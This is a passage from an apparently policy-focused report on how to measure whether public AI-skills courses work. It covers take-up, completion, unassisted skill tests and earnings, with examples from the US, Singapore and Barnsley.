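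|---|---|---|
| Take-up | Share of all eligible people in the group who start | Total enrolment |
| Completion | Share of starters, and of all eligible people, who finish | Satisfaction among those who finish |
| Unassisted skill | Results on a test without AI some weeks later, compared with similar people not yet offered the course | Confidence, or work done with AI |
| Later earnings | Pay after one year and after several, counting people without work as earning nothing | Pay of those who found a job |

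A scheme can look successful by total enrolment while widening the gap between graduates and other adults. Suppose 3,000 graduates and 7,000 other adults are eligible, and 600 graduates and 400 others enrol. The organisers could truthfully report that 40% of learners had no degree, but take-up would be 20% among graduates and under 6% among everyone else.

The American course collects people's phone numbers, so it could text them before the first lesson and again a month after the last to ask how far they went in school and how often they use AI. Without asking about schooling, the department cannot tell whether the course reached less educated people.

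Singapore plans to measure more than that. When a member of parliament asked how the government would judge the free subscriptions, the Ministry of Manpower said it would track take-up, patterns of use and whether people keep using the tools during and after the six months (*Written Answer to PQ on Complimentary Subscription to Premium AI Tools* (2026), reported by Human Resources Online). It may also survey people's confidence in using AI at work. Continued use is a good test of whether a habit has formed, but confidence is a poor measure of skill. Some of the Chinese students who mostly copied the AI's answers became keener to study with it.

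Barnsley's projects are too small to measure an effect on pay, which usually takes thousands of people. They could still publish take-up, completion and test results for each firm. If there are more volunteers than places, drawing lots for who goes first would provide a comparison group at almost no cost. To measure the effect on pay, the government would have to pool many such projects and follow people through tax records for several years.
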